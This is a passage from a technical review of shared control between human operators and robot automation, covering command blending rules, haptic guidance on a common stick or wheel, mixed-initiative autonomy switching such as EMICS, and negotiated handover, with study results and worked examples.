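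The gripper follows a separate rule. After the user opens or closes it, the policy cannot change it for five seconds on the real robot or, in simulation, until the policy has switched its own gripper command twice.

The agreement rule changes sharply with the angle.

| Angle between the commands | Machine share α | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 60° | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 |
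| 120° | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| 180° | 0.002 | 0.998 |

When the commands directly oppose each other, the rule is almost the same as operator priority. If a rover's operator commands 1.0 m/s forward and the policy commands 0.5 m/s in reverse, the rover would drive forward at 0.996 m/s. The size of the command has no effect on α, so even a small operator command opposing the policy nearly stops the robot.

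Partial disagreement is harder to handle. If the operator steers 30° left of the post and the policy 30° right, the commands are 60° apart, so the policy gets 95% of the weight and the rover passes on the right, against the operator's wishes. If they steer 45° left and 45° right, the commands are 90° apart, the weights are equal and the rover hits the post. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their blends can cause such collisions. An operator can avoid this by exaggerating. If the policy steers 30° right, pushing the stick directly left puts the commands 120° apart and gives the operator 95% of the weight. This only helps operators who know the rule or discover it by accident.

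Zhou and colleagues did not tell the 14 participants which rule was active. In simulation, participants watched the robot on a screen as they placed cups on plates and put objects in drawers. With a real arm, they watched through a webcam as they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup. They did each task three times with each rule and three times by teleoperation alone. One participant could not do the real-arm tasks because of a set-up problem.

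| | Policy alone | Teleoperation | Agreement-based blending | Equal blending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Success, hardware | 8.3% | 34.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Time with user input, simulation | 0% | 100% | 42.9% | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Time with user input, hardware | 0% | 100% | 43.0% | 45.4% | 44.3% |
| Workload (0 to 100), simulation | – | 49.0 | 31.1 | 53.1 | 32.2 |
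| Workload (0 to 100), hardware | – | 53.8 | 41.2 | 38.5 | 36.2 |

All three rules were significantly more successful than teleoperation on hardware, but only agreement-based blending was in simulation. Equal blending did no better than teleoperation in simulation. This may be because one of the tasks required the user to keep moving in the opposite direction to the policy, so an equal blend cancelled much of the user's command. Agreement-based blending and takeover avoid this by giving the user nearly all the weight in that situation.

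Takeover, which does not mix the commands, had the highest success rate on hardware and the most first-place votes there, 6 of 13. In simulation, agreement-based blending received 7 of 14 first-place votes and takeover received 6. Zhou and colleagues compared each rule's success rate with that of teleoperation but did not test the rules against each other, so the order on hardware may be due to chance. The results show that a person and an unreliable policy can do much better together than either does alone, but not that mixing the commands is better than letting the user override the policy.

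Hiding the rule from participants kept their expectations from influencing the ratings, but they also had to learn each rule by feel. Someone who knew that the agreement rule favours exaggerated corrections might have done better with it.

Sharing control improved skilled operators' speed more than their success. On ten altered simulation tasks, the policy alone succeeded 15.0% of the time, while expert users succeeded 92.6% to 97.4% of the time with the three rules and 98.8% by teleoperation. Their successful attempts took 11.1 to 13.2 s with the rules and 46.0 s by teleoperation. Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms. On a physical robot, sharing control made him 15.5% faster with no loss of success, but he rated the workload of teleoperation lower and ranked it first.

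### Regaining control during a correction

In agreement-based blending, pushing the stick further does not increase the operator's share. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, use a rule in which it does. Their aim is to collect corrections for retraining a policy, but the blend has to let the person correct the robot promptly. The rule combines three quantities: the similarity S between the commands (the cosine of the angle), the policy's confidence C that the situation resembles its training data, and the size M of the person's input, from 0 to 1. The target for the machine share is

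α = f(S) × f(C), where f(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

If the commands agree perfectly and the policy is fully confident, a light push of 0.2 gives the policy a share of 0.91. A push of 0.5 reduces this to 0.25, and a full push reduces it almost to zero, so a frustrated operator who naturally pushes harder gains more control. When the commands partly disagree, the rule also favours the operator more than the agreement rule of Zhou and colleagues does. With commands 60° apart and a light push, the policy's share is 0.11, compared with 0.95 under their rule, so the rover would pass the post on the operator's side.

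The software calculates separate shares for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so an operator can correct the height of a gripper while the policy controls its angle. The software moves α only halfway to its target at each step so that control does not change abruptly.

Smith and colleagues measured how long after the start of a correction the robot's motion came within 20% of the direction and speed the person commanded. In a simulated coffee-making task, the median was 0.20 s with their rule, 0.15 s when the person took over completely, and 1.15 s with a fixed share of 0.5. A rover travelling at 0.5 m/s would cover 10 cm in 0.20 s and 58 cm in 1.15 s. With a fixed blend, the person never gets full control, so the robot presumably can't closely match their command until the policy's own command moves toward it.

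In a study with 14 novices on two real tasks, blending led to faster completion and fewer steps with human input than complete takeover. The robot's motion also changed less abruptly when corrections began and ended, but the ratings were evidence against any difference in perceived smoothness. Workload results were inconclusive. The participants' hand controller did not push back, so they had to judge their share of control from the robot's motion. A powered stick or wheel can let the operator feel the automation's command directly.

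## Haptic shared control through a common stick or wheel

In haptic shared control, the operator and the automation push on the same stick or wheel, whose resulting position the robot follows. A motor applies the automation's force, so the operator feels it. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, suggest that the earliest example may be Louis Rosenberg's virtual fixtures of 1993, simulated surfaces that guide the hand or keep it out of forbidden areas.

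### How two forces set one course

The simplest guidance law treats the motor as a spring:

force = stiffness × (automation's target position − current position)

Suppose the sideways position of a joystick steers a rover, and a post is straight ahead. The automation is set to pass on the right, so its target stick position is 2 cm right of centre. The operator wants to pass on the left, which means holding the stick 2 cm left of centre, 4 cm from the automation's target. The table ignores friction and the stick's own centring spring.

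| Guidance stiffness | Force needed to hold the stick 2 cm left | Where a 3 N push to the left leaves the stick |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N/m | 4 N | 1 cm left |
| 1,000 N/m | 40 N | 1.7 cm right |

The operator can hold their own course with a push equal to the weight of 400 g at low stiffness, but would need ten times that force at high stiffness. If the operator lets go, the stick moves to the automation's target and the automation drives.

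An arm also behaves roughly like a spring. If the arm pulls toward position x_h with stiffness k_h, and the motor pulls toward x_m with stiffness k_m, the stick settles where the forces balance:

x = (k_h x_h + k_m x_m) / (k_h + k_m)

Haptic shared control through a common stick or wheel blends the operator's and the machine's commands. The machine's share is α = k_m/(k_h + k_m), where k_m is the stiffness of the guidance and k_h is the stiffness of the operator's arm. The operator can lower α by tensing their muscles, which stiffens the arm. With a guidance stiffness of 100 N/m, α is 0.5 if the arm's stiffness is also 100 N/m and 0.25 if it is 300 N/m.

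Like a software blend, a shared stick can average two safe courses into a collision. If the operator steers left around the post and the autonomy steers right with equal stiffness, the stick settles in the centre and the rover heads for the post. But the operator feels a 2 N push to the right and can see that their hand is short of where they wanted it. In a software blend, the stick would be 2 cm to the left while the rover drove straight ahead, and the operator could notice the difference only on the video.

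A powered stick lacks this benefit if the software adds the automation's command after reading the stick. Abbink, Mulder and Boer describe an aircraft system in which centring the stick let the automation steer, while the pilot felt the automation's actions as disturbances to resist. They expect pilots to find it hard to tell when and how to disagree with such a system, because the stick's position no longer shows the command the aircraft receives.

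### The case for felt forces

Abbink, Mulder and Boer call the guidance stiffness the level of haptic authority. At zero stiffness, the operator steers manually, and at very high stiffness the system is in effect an autopilot. Authority can shift smoothly through the levels in between instead of switching. They also argue that operators can continuously feel when the automation's command differs from theirs, and that they remain in control as long as the guidance force never exceeds their strength.

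The last condition depends on the designer. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system that teaches racing drivers, with levels of assistance ranging from full driver control to full automation. At the highest level, the motor counteracts the driver's torque to keep the driver from turning the wheel.

Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, tested weak guidance, with torque limited to 0.82 Nm, well below the limits of human strength. Eleven people drove a simulated car along the centreline of a winding road, with and without a virtual spring of 1.2 Nm per radian on the steering wheel. Guidance reduced their deviation from the centreline by 30%. When drivers could see the screen only in one-second glimpses on request, guidance reduced the viewing time they needed by 29%.

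These are comparisons with manual steering, as in most research on shared control. Abbink, Mulder and Boer add that researchers often assumed the automation producing the forces was perfect, and that nobody had yet proved that feeling the forces helps people catch the automation's errors.

### Resisting a safe path

Operators often push against safe guidance because they would have taken a different path. Drivers like to cut bends, for example, while many guidance systems pull them toward the middle of the lane.

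In *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control*, De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2016) tried to reduce these conflict forces by moving the guided path toward the operator's own. Twelve people used a hand controller to steer a dot, representing a nuclear fuel rod, around a walled circuit. The guidance initially followed either the centreline or each person's average unguided path, then either stayed fixed or adapted after each lap.

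De Jonge's thesis, *The Effect of Online Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control* (2012), gives the adaptation rule:

new path point = 0.2 × operator's position + 0.8 × old path point

The rule applied only where the operator was at least 2.5 mm from the path, and the path could not come within 2.5 mm of a wall. If an operator kept cutting a corner by 10 mm, the path would move 2 mm toward them after the first lap and 1.6 mm after the second. After seven laps, the gap would be 2.1 mm and the path would stop moving. At the stiffness used (100 N/m), the force at that corner would fall from 1 N to 0.21 N.

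| Guidance | Mean guidance force | Wall hits per 20 laps | Steering corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centreline, fixed | 0.201 N | 0.33 | 238°/s |
| Own path, fixed | 0.211 N | 0.28 | 205°/s |
| Centreline, adapting | 0.136 N | 0.31 | 213°/s |
| Own path, adapting | 0.137 N | 0.25 | 205°/s |

Adaptation reduced the guidance force by about a third, whichever path it started from. This reduction partly follows from the design, since the software calculated the force from the distance between operator and path, and adaptation moves the path closer. Participants also rated fixed guidance as significantly more counteracting, which is more independent evidence. Adaptation did not significantly affect wall hits, completion time or workload.

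Without adaptation, guidance along a person's own path reduced steering corrections, and eleven of the twelve participants preferred it to guidance along the centreline, but the mean force did not fall. De Jonge and colleagues explain that people change their preferred path when guided. Participants moved faster with guidance, and a path recorded at low speed no longer suited them. *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control* (Boink, van Paassen and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar result in cars. Tuning the guidance to each driver matched their steering angles better but did not meaningfully reduce steering torques, because differences in timing and lane position remained.

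Changing when the guidance acts may matter more. A spring produces no force until the car leaves the target path, so it cannot help a driver who is on that path steer into a bend. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, added a torque that turns the wheel into the bend even when there is no error to correct. They also replaced the centreline as the target path with one modelled on average driving. Sixteen people drove a simulated car with this controller, with an older one that followed the centreline, and without guidance. Compared with the older controller, the new one reduced how often opposing torques occurred by a factor of 2.3 and drivers' torque by a factor of 3.2. Ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

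Drivers also applied 2.8 times less torque than in manual driving. Scholtens and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers accepted the guidance, but an inattentive driver who let the wheel turn by itself would also apply little torque. A low conflict force therefore does not show that the operator agrees with the automation, or even knows what the system is doing.

### Yielding to guidance that is wrong

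In Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment, 30 obstacles stood on the centreline, and the automation could not detect them. The drivers knew that they alone were responsible for avoiding the obstacles. They hit 0.57% of them without guidance (about 2 of the 330 that the group passed) and 2.8% with it (about 9). When drivers could see the road only in glimpses, guidance raised the rate from 1.8% to 6.4%. The automation alone would have hit every obstacle, so the drivers still overrode the guidance nearly every time. But its weak force toward the wrong course caused some collisions, even though the drivers knew the automation's limits and were strong enough to resist it.

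George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous automation error in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Twenty-four people overtook traffic in a simulator while the automation helped to steer. On every assisted drive, it steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. In half of these drives, the driver's and the automation's torques both acted on the wheel throughout. In the other half, the automation lost its authority when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 Nm and regained it gradually after the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for a second.

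The more the driver's and automation's torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Drivers also said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while subtle guidance in the direction they intended improved it. This complicates the idea that force should communicate disagreement, because the force that alerts a driver also makes the steering harder to correct. George and colleagues regard their findings as preliminary because the participants were similar young adults from one university community.

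### Overshooting when the force disappears

An operator who is pushing against guidance will overshoot if the guidance suddenly stops. In the rover example, an operator with an arm stiffness of 300 N/m who holds the stick 2 cm left against a force of 4 N is pulling toward a point 3.3 cm left. If the motor switches off, the stick jumps 1.3 cm further left before the operator can react. An operator who has been relying on the guidance may instead steer too little when it stops.

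In a driving simulator, 32 people drove with different kinds of guidance, which the experimenters switched off without warning just before a bend. The drivers' maximum distance from the lane centre in that bend averaged 0.46 m after manual steering, 0.56 m after continuous guidance and 0.68 m after guidance twice as strong. Those who had been resisting continuous guidance tended to stray toward the inside of the bend. The effect was brief, and it was not measurable after guidance that acted only when the car was heading more than 0.5 m off centre. However, drivers found this occasional guidance less satisfying than the normal continuous kind.

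### Adapting the guidance to the person

If the stiffness changes during a task, the designer has to decide how it should respond when the operator leaves the automation's path. The operator may be making a mistake, which calls for a stiffer stick, or may have a good reason, which calls for a softer one. An early Delft system stiffened the steering wheel as the car moved away from the centreline. According to *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* (Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2019), this increased the conflict torques and did not let drivers settle for a position that was good enough. The controller in that paper sets stiffness by how soon the car would cross the lane boundary, which allows for a driver who is off centre but not in danger.

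The controller in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) instead lowers its own stiffness when driver and automation disagree. This reduces the disagreement, but it also means the controller yields to a driver who is wrong. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues let operators set the strength of the guidance through their grip on the controller. They tested this with eight people and suggest it could serve as a manual override if the guidance malfunctions.

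Abbink, Mulder and Boer describe guidance with negative stiffness for an obstacle that the driver could pass on either side. The motor pushes the wheel away from the collision course in whichever direction the driver starts to turn, then guides them along that side. In a simulator, drivers crashed less and needed less force with this guidance than with manual steering. With such a rule, the rover's stick would not settle in the centre while the rover faced the post.

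The shape of the force also determines how much freedom the operator has. Boulay, Vulliez and Daney (2026), in *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation*, compared three laws with 20 people who steered a robot's camera among obstacles to photograph plants:

- A spring pulled the operator back to a path and reached the controller's maximum force, 12 N, only 2 cm away from it.
- A guiding tube applied no force within 8 cm of the path, then a stiff one beyond that.
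- A potential field attracted the operator to the goal and repelled them from obstacles, with a pull that faded far from the goal.

The spring worked best in cluttered layouts and the potential field in open ones, though the potential field was risky near obstacles. The tube was a compromise between the two. The size of the force correlated with participants' ratings of comfort and trust, so Boulay and colleagues propose measuring it during the task to help choose the most suitable law.

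*Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) learns a path from a few points demonstrated by people and varies the stiffness with the uncertainty about that path. This adapts the guidance to whoever gave the demonstrations, but the current operator may still want to go another way. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) instead adapts the stiffness of the remote robot's arm, using images from cameras on its wrist. Participants found the robot significantly more predictable and controllable than with a constant stiffness, but this does not show how they would respond to changing forces on their own hands.

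Changing the stiffness can itself make the stick unstable. When the stick is held 4 cm from its target, the spring stores 0.08 J at 100 N/m and 0.8 J at 1,000 N/m. If the software stiffens the spring while the operator is resisting, the motor adds energy that can throw the stick when the operator relaxes. As a remedy, *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) suggests energy tanks, which are software budgets that limit how much energy the motor may add.

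### Delay on the link

Delay can also turn a guiding spring into a source of vibration. Suppose the robot's computer calculates the force and returns it over a link with a total delay T. The force then reflects where the stick was T seconds ago. For a short delay, and a stick moving at speed v, this gives

force ≈ stiffness × (target − current position) + stiffness × T × v

The extra term pushes the stick in the direction it is already moving, so the motor is still pushing when the stick reaches the target, and the stick overshoots in each direction. The swings grow unless damping, a resistance proportional to speed, exceeds stiffness × T. Boulay and colleagues' spring had a stiffness of 600 N/m and damping of 17 N·s/m. By this estimate, it would remain stable with delays up to about 0.03 s, not counting the damping of the operator's hand. With a delay of 0.1 s, the stiffness would have to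 fall to about 170 N/m, which limits how much authority the automation can have over a slow link.

Boulay and colleagues avoid sending forces over the link by calculating them in the hand controller's own control loop, 1,000 times a second, and exchanging only position data with the robot. On a long link, the robot's reported position would be out of date, so basing the spring on the stick's position, which the local computer can measure immediately, would be safer. This keeps the stick steady, but the automation's target may still arrive late. If the target is two seconds old, the stick may push the operator to steer around a post that the rover has already passed.

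## Repeated switching when operator and automation can each take control

When the operator and the automation disagree over a shared control stick, the stick settles somewhere between their commands. In a rover with separate levels of autonomy, only one of them drives at a time, so when they disagree, one changes the level and the other may then change it back.

Under mixed-initiative control, the operator and the automation can each change the level of autonomy. Jiang and Arkin write that "humans and robots opportunistically seize (relinquish) initiative from (to) each other" during a mission. Turns are not set in advance, so each side has to judge when it would do better than the other. The automation can take over when the operator is overloaded or has lost the radio link. But Jiang and Arkin consider the handoff a weak point in teamwork, and most of the systems they surveyed did nothing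 to coordinate it.

### How EMICS decides to change the level

*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes in detail the kind of switcher that Chiou tested in his thesis. It is called the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS). EMICS can switch the robot from teleoperation to autonomous navigation or back, and the operator can do the same by pressing a button.

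EMICS compares the robot's speed with that of an "expert", a second navigation planner that works from an idealised map without sensor noise or unexpected obstacles. The difference between the two speeds is the error, e. Any driver slows down now and then, so EMICS uses a running average, E, which it updates as follows:

new E = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × old E

The 0.06 is a smoothing factor, not the machine share. The error can't exceed 0.1 m/s, because the robot's limited acceleration restricts how far the expert's speed can differ from the current speed. If the robot stands still when it should be moving, the average error takes 20 updates to rise from zero past the large-error threshold of 0.07 m/s. With a steady error of 0.05 m/s, the average would never reach the threshold.

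EMICS then applies three rules:

- If the error is small or medium, keep the current level.
- If the error is large and the robot is standing still or moving forward, change the level.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, keep the current level, because the driver is probably backing out of a tight spot.

Chiou and colleagues set the threshold and the smoothing factor by replaying recordings from their earlier human-initiative experiment and searching for the values that best matched the times when operators had pressed the button. The threshold therefore reflects how much lost progress those operators tolerated in one simulated maze.

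When the robot is making poor progress, EMICS hands control to the other side without identifying the cause. This makes sense if the other side can fix the problem and both sides accept the change. Chiou and colleagues explicitly assume both conditions.

### A detour to read a sign

In their experiment with a real robot, operators had to drive to the centre of each room, from which they could see everything they needed to find. Some drove closer to a hazard sign anyway to read its letters. Because EMICS still had the centre of the room as the goal, it treated the detour as poor performance.

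The table shows how a conflict could unfold if EMICS updates the average ten times a second, the error stays at its maximum throughout the detour, and the operator needs one second to respond to a takeover. After every change of level, EMICS resets the average and cannot make another change for a couple of seconds, assumed here to be two.

| Time | Event | Who drives next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Operator leaves the planned path to approach the sign | Operator |
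| 2 s | Average error passes the threshold and EMICS changes the level | Automation |
| 3 s | Operator presses the button and turns back toward the sign | Operator |
| 5 s | Pause ends and EMICS starts averaging again from zero | Operator |
| 7 s | Average error passes the threshold again | Automation |
| 8 s | Operator presses the button again | Operator |

The cycle repeats every five seconds until the operator reads the sign or gives up. The robot's top speed is 0.4 m/s, so each second of autonomous driving can undo up to 0.4 m of the approach.

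The pause only delays the next takeover, because when it ends the operator still hasn't read the sign and the error is still large. Chiou and colleagues conclude that the conflict lasts several seconds, longer than the pause. A much longer pause would bring back the trade-off of a timed joystick override, because the robot would stand idle if the operator turned to another task just after pressing the button.

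EMICS also does not take into account that the operator has just overruled it, which is good evidence that the operator is paying attention and has a reason to drive. Its performance measure gives the same error for a robot that has stopped in front of a sign and one whose operator has turned away to do something else, but the automation should take over only in the second case. The rule about reversing makes a similar distinction, but only for one manoeuvre that the designers foresaw.

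EMICS announced each change of level to the operator with an alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen. The operator in the example would know when the automation was driving, but not why it kept taking over. The operator could inform EMICS of the detour only by pressing the button again.

### Mixed initiative in simulation

Chiou and colleagues first tested EMICS in the simulated maze from their human-initiative experiment, with the same sensor noise and picture task. Sixteen of the original 24 participants returned, and each drove once with mixed initiative and once with a version in which only the software could change the level of autonomy. The researchers compared these runs with the same participants' earlier human-initiative runs.

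| Mean result | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative | Software alone changes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Time for the picture task | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Rated workload | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Mixed initiative was significantly faster than either alternative. Compared with human initiative, it also significantly reduced workload and the time participants needed for the picture task. Differences in collisions were not significant.

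EMICS made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes of level in an average mixed-initiative run. Those few changes could still explain much of the 44 s gain over human initiative, because leaving the robot idle during a single picture task loses about 40 s. Several participants said informally that they trusted EMICS to keep the robot moving if they neglected it.

Practice could also explain the gain. The human-initiative runs had taken place seven months earlier, so the maze was already familiar when participants tried mixed initiative. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that participants also did better when only the software could change the level, so practice at choosing when to switch cannot be the whole explanation. Participants could still have benefited from practice at driving, at the picture task and in that particular maze. Comparing the two newer modes avoids the seven-month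 gap, and in that comparison participants did better with a button than without one.

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, by Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, reports that human initiative and mixed initiative performed equally in a separate experiment on pure navigation, with a different group of ten people using each mode. A modest difference could easily go undetected in groups this small, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole gain in the maze to mixed initiative.

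### Mixed initiative with a real robot

The second experiment took place in a university building, where 12 volunteers drove a robot through a corridor, two offices and an open area in a mock search for disaster victims. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After leaving each search area, participants had to mark the victim, the hazard sign and the robot's route on a paper floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser scanner, and weak Wi-Fi delayed commands and video in one office. Each participant used all three modes, in varying order.

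| Mean result | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 327.9 s | 349.5 s | 366.3 s |
| Changes of level | 9.08 | 15.08 | – |
| Collisions | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Rated workload | 25.9 | 29.9 | 38.9 |

Completion time differed significantly only between human initiative and teleoperation. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment does not show that it was slower than human initiative. Mixed initiative produced significantly more changes of level. Collisions were rare in every mode, with no significant differences.

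On average, EMICS made 3.42 of the 15.08 changes under mixed initiative. Operators made the other 11.66, which is 2.58 more than they made under human initiative. This is roughly the increase that would occur if operators reversed most of EMICS's changes and otherwise used the button as before. However, Chiou and colleagues did not count reversals, so the averages are only indirect evidence of conflict.

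Many participants generally trusted EMICS because some of its changes made sense, but they also felt that it kept them from driving freely and was intrusive at times. Some considered it redundant because the button was easy enough to use. Besides the detours to signs, Chiou and colleagues describe EMICS taking over while operators were struggling through the narrowed doorway.

The researchers believe that conflict over control was the main reason mixed initiative did less well than in simulation, but they are cautious about the statistical evidence. Participants took longer in runs where EMICS changed the level of autonomy more often (a correlation of 0.68). Conflicts may have slowed them down, or EMICS may have intervened more because they were already driving poorly.

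### Removing one side's authority

A designer can prevent this cycle by letting only one side change the level. Under human initiative, only the operator can change it, which means relying on someone who is busy. In the simulated maze, letting only the software change it led to the fewest changes of level and the lowest workload.

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025) compared having the robot change the level of autonomy with having the operator change it, in a simulated office. The task went more efficiently and with less workload when the robot changed the level, but operators had poorer situation awareness than when they changed it themselves. The study did not include mixed initiative. Its results suggest that an operator who cannot change the level may be less prepared to drive when the robot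 hands over control.

### Estimating attention and intent

Another remedy is to give the software the information it lacked in the sign example. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues extended EMICS into HierEMICS in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022). HierEMICS uses the operator's gaze to estimate whether they are attending to the robot, and separately estimates where they intend to drive. Seven rules, arranged by how critical the situation is, determine when the level of autonomy changes.

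With these estimates, the software can in principle distinguish an operator who is watching the video and steering toward a sign from one who has turned away to draw on a floor plan. The estimate of intent may still fail if the operator is heading somewhere the software does not consider a possible destination. Goal prediction can fail in the same way when operator and autonomous commands are blended.

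In a simulated disaster with 13 participants, the experimenters counted an average of 9.92 conflicts per trial with EMICS and 4.77 with HierEMICS. The participants counted slightly fewer, 9.00 and 3.85. Changes of level fell from 28.15 to 16.38. Each conflict involves at least two changes, one by the software and one by the operator, so the drop of about five conflicts could account for about ten of the twelve fewer changes. By the same estimate, conflicts still made up more than half of the changes with HierEMICS.

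Collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23 per trial, equivalent to a total of 16 falling to 3 across the 13 participants. The published p-value for this difference is 0.23, which would not be significant, but the test statistic (Z = −2.266) corresponds to about 0.023, so the printed value is probably a typing error. Completion time did not change significantly. Because HierEMICS added the attention and intent estimates at once, the comparison doesn't show which of them reduced collisions.

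### Choosing the level by terrain

EMICS reacts only after the robot has made poor progress for a while. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tried a switcher that chooses the level before the robot enters each stretch of its route. For stretch i, it selects

level = argmax H(Fᵢ, a), over all available levels a

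where Fᵢ is the set of difficulties in that stretch, such as uneven ground or laser noise, and H is the robot's expected "health" at level a. Health is a single score that combines several signs of how badly conditions are degrading the robot's performance. Ramesh and colleagues took the expected scores from earlier simulations and stored them in a table. If the table gives a higher score for manual control on rough ground with a noisy scanner, the switcher hands control to the operator as the robot arrives there. The operator can still override the choice.

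Fifteen people used both this predictive switcher and EMICS to drive a simulated robot through an arena with obstacles, rough ground and sensor noise. They also did a picture-comparison task when they had time. Because of a technical error, only 14 of them had usable data.

| Mean result | EMICS | Predictive switcher | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.43 | 2.21 | Yes |
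| Conflicts reported by the operator | 3.86 | 1.71 | Yes |
| Changes of level | 13.71 | 11.79 | No |
| Time to finish | 170.9 s | 177.8 s | No |
| Share of time under manual control | 36.3% | 44.6% | Yes |
| Response time in the picture task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s | Yes |

Nine participants preferred the predictive switcher, four had no preference and one preferred EMICS. One participant liked getting control before the trouble was visible, which suggests that an early handover can also serve as a warning. The slower responses in the picture task are probably due to the extra time spent driving by hand.

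The predictive switcher had an important advantage in this test because Ramesh and colleagues had programmed in the type of difficulty in each stretch by hand. Neither the operator nor the robot's path planner knew where the difficulties were, and EMICS could respond only to the robot's progress. A robot in a collapsed building would have to recognise rough ground or a dusty corridor for itself, and each mistake could lead to a change of autonomy level that the operator wants to reverse.

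Even perfect terrain assessment might not solve the problem of the sign. If the floor around the sign is smooth and the scanner works well, the table may select autonomous navigation regardless of what the operator wants to look at. The predictive switcher chooses a control mode when the robot enters a stretch, so it may interrupt less often than EMICS, but it does not estimate the operator's intent.

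Ramesh and colleagues also warn that dividing the route into smaller stretches could cause several changes in the level of autonomy in quick succession. They propose varying it gradually by blending the operator's commands with the autonomous ones. This would remove the abrupt changes but may not improve operators' performance. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) reports similar outcomes for shared control and operator-controlled switching on a simulated telepresence robot.

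### Counting conflicts

In Ramesh and colleagues' study, the experimenter counted a conflict whenever the operator reversed a change the software had made within the previous two seconds. Participants were also supposed to say "Conflict" whenever they disagreed with a change. With EMICS, they reported 40% fewer conflicts than the experimenter counted, perhaps because they forgot to speak up while driving. The two-second limit can also miss conflicts, since an operator who is looking at the picture task may take three seconds to reverse a change they disagree with.

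Either method can count a single reversal as a conflict, even if the software then leaves the operator in control. The published averages do not distinguish a robot that changes level twice from one that goes back and forth six times over the same sign, which is a much bigger problem. Counts are also hard to compare across experiments. EMICS produced 9.92 conflicts per trial in the HierEMICS study and 6.43 in the other, which used a different arena and different tasks.

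A lower count of conflicts may mean that the software made better choices, or that operators challenged fewer of its bad ones. The participant who preferred EMICS said that it made "silly mistakes" that were easy to correct, while the predictive switcher might make smarter mistakes that were harder to detect. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant difference in the robot's average health between the two systems, so the fall in conflicts is the clearer result.

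Both remedies cut observed conflicts by at least half, but neither significantly changed completion time. This weakens the case that conflict slowed operators of the real robot. However, both studies took place in simulation, and with 13 or 14 participants, either could have missed a useful time saving.

### Training and professional operators

Ramesh and colleagues did not train participants on either switcher, to avoid influencing their expectations. Some conflicts with EMICS may therefore have occurred because participants did not know what triggered it. An operator who knows the rules could stop EMICS from taking over by reversing briefly or by not standing still for long.

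Familiarity may also help. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) gave participants 20 to 25 minutes of training, including an explanation of how the switcher worked. Among the ten who used mixed initiative, those who felt more strongly that they and the robot understood each other's intentions changed the autonomy level less often and finished sooner. It is unclear which caused which, because people who were already driving well may have had less reason to disagree with the software.

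Most participants in these experiments were not professional robot operators. Chiou and colleagues recruited mainly university students and staff, about half of Ramesh and colleagues' participants had never operated heavy machinery remotely, and Panagopoulos and colleagues call for tests with experts. Professionals might understand the automation better, but they might also have more reasons to leave the planned path. However, operators in a real emergency may also be inexperienced. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, power plant workers had to operate robots after only brief training, often for hours at a time in protective suits.

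## Negotiated handover by request, consent or concession

EMICS changed the level of autonomy before notifying the operator. Chiou and colleagues call this an "aggressive override" and suggest that the operator and the software negotiate instead. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could then refuse to hand over control, and the software could require a switch in a critical situation. However, negotiation takes time, during which either the operator or the software must command the robot.

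### From request to confirmation

A full handover has five states. The default in the last column is the designer's choice of what happens if there is no agreement, such as leaving control where it is or stopping the robot.

| State | What happens | Who commands the robot | On refusal or silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One side asks to take control or to give it up | Current holder | – |
| Acknowledgement | The other side signals that it has received the request | Current holder | Repeat the request, then apply the default |
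| Readiness check | The side that would take over checks that it can drive, and the other side agrees | Current holder, or nobody if the holder cannot continue safely | Apply the default |
| Transfer | The software switches to the new source of commands | New holder, ideally from a standstill | Cancel the switch |
| Confirmation | The new holder sends a signal or a first command | New holder | Stop the robot |

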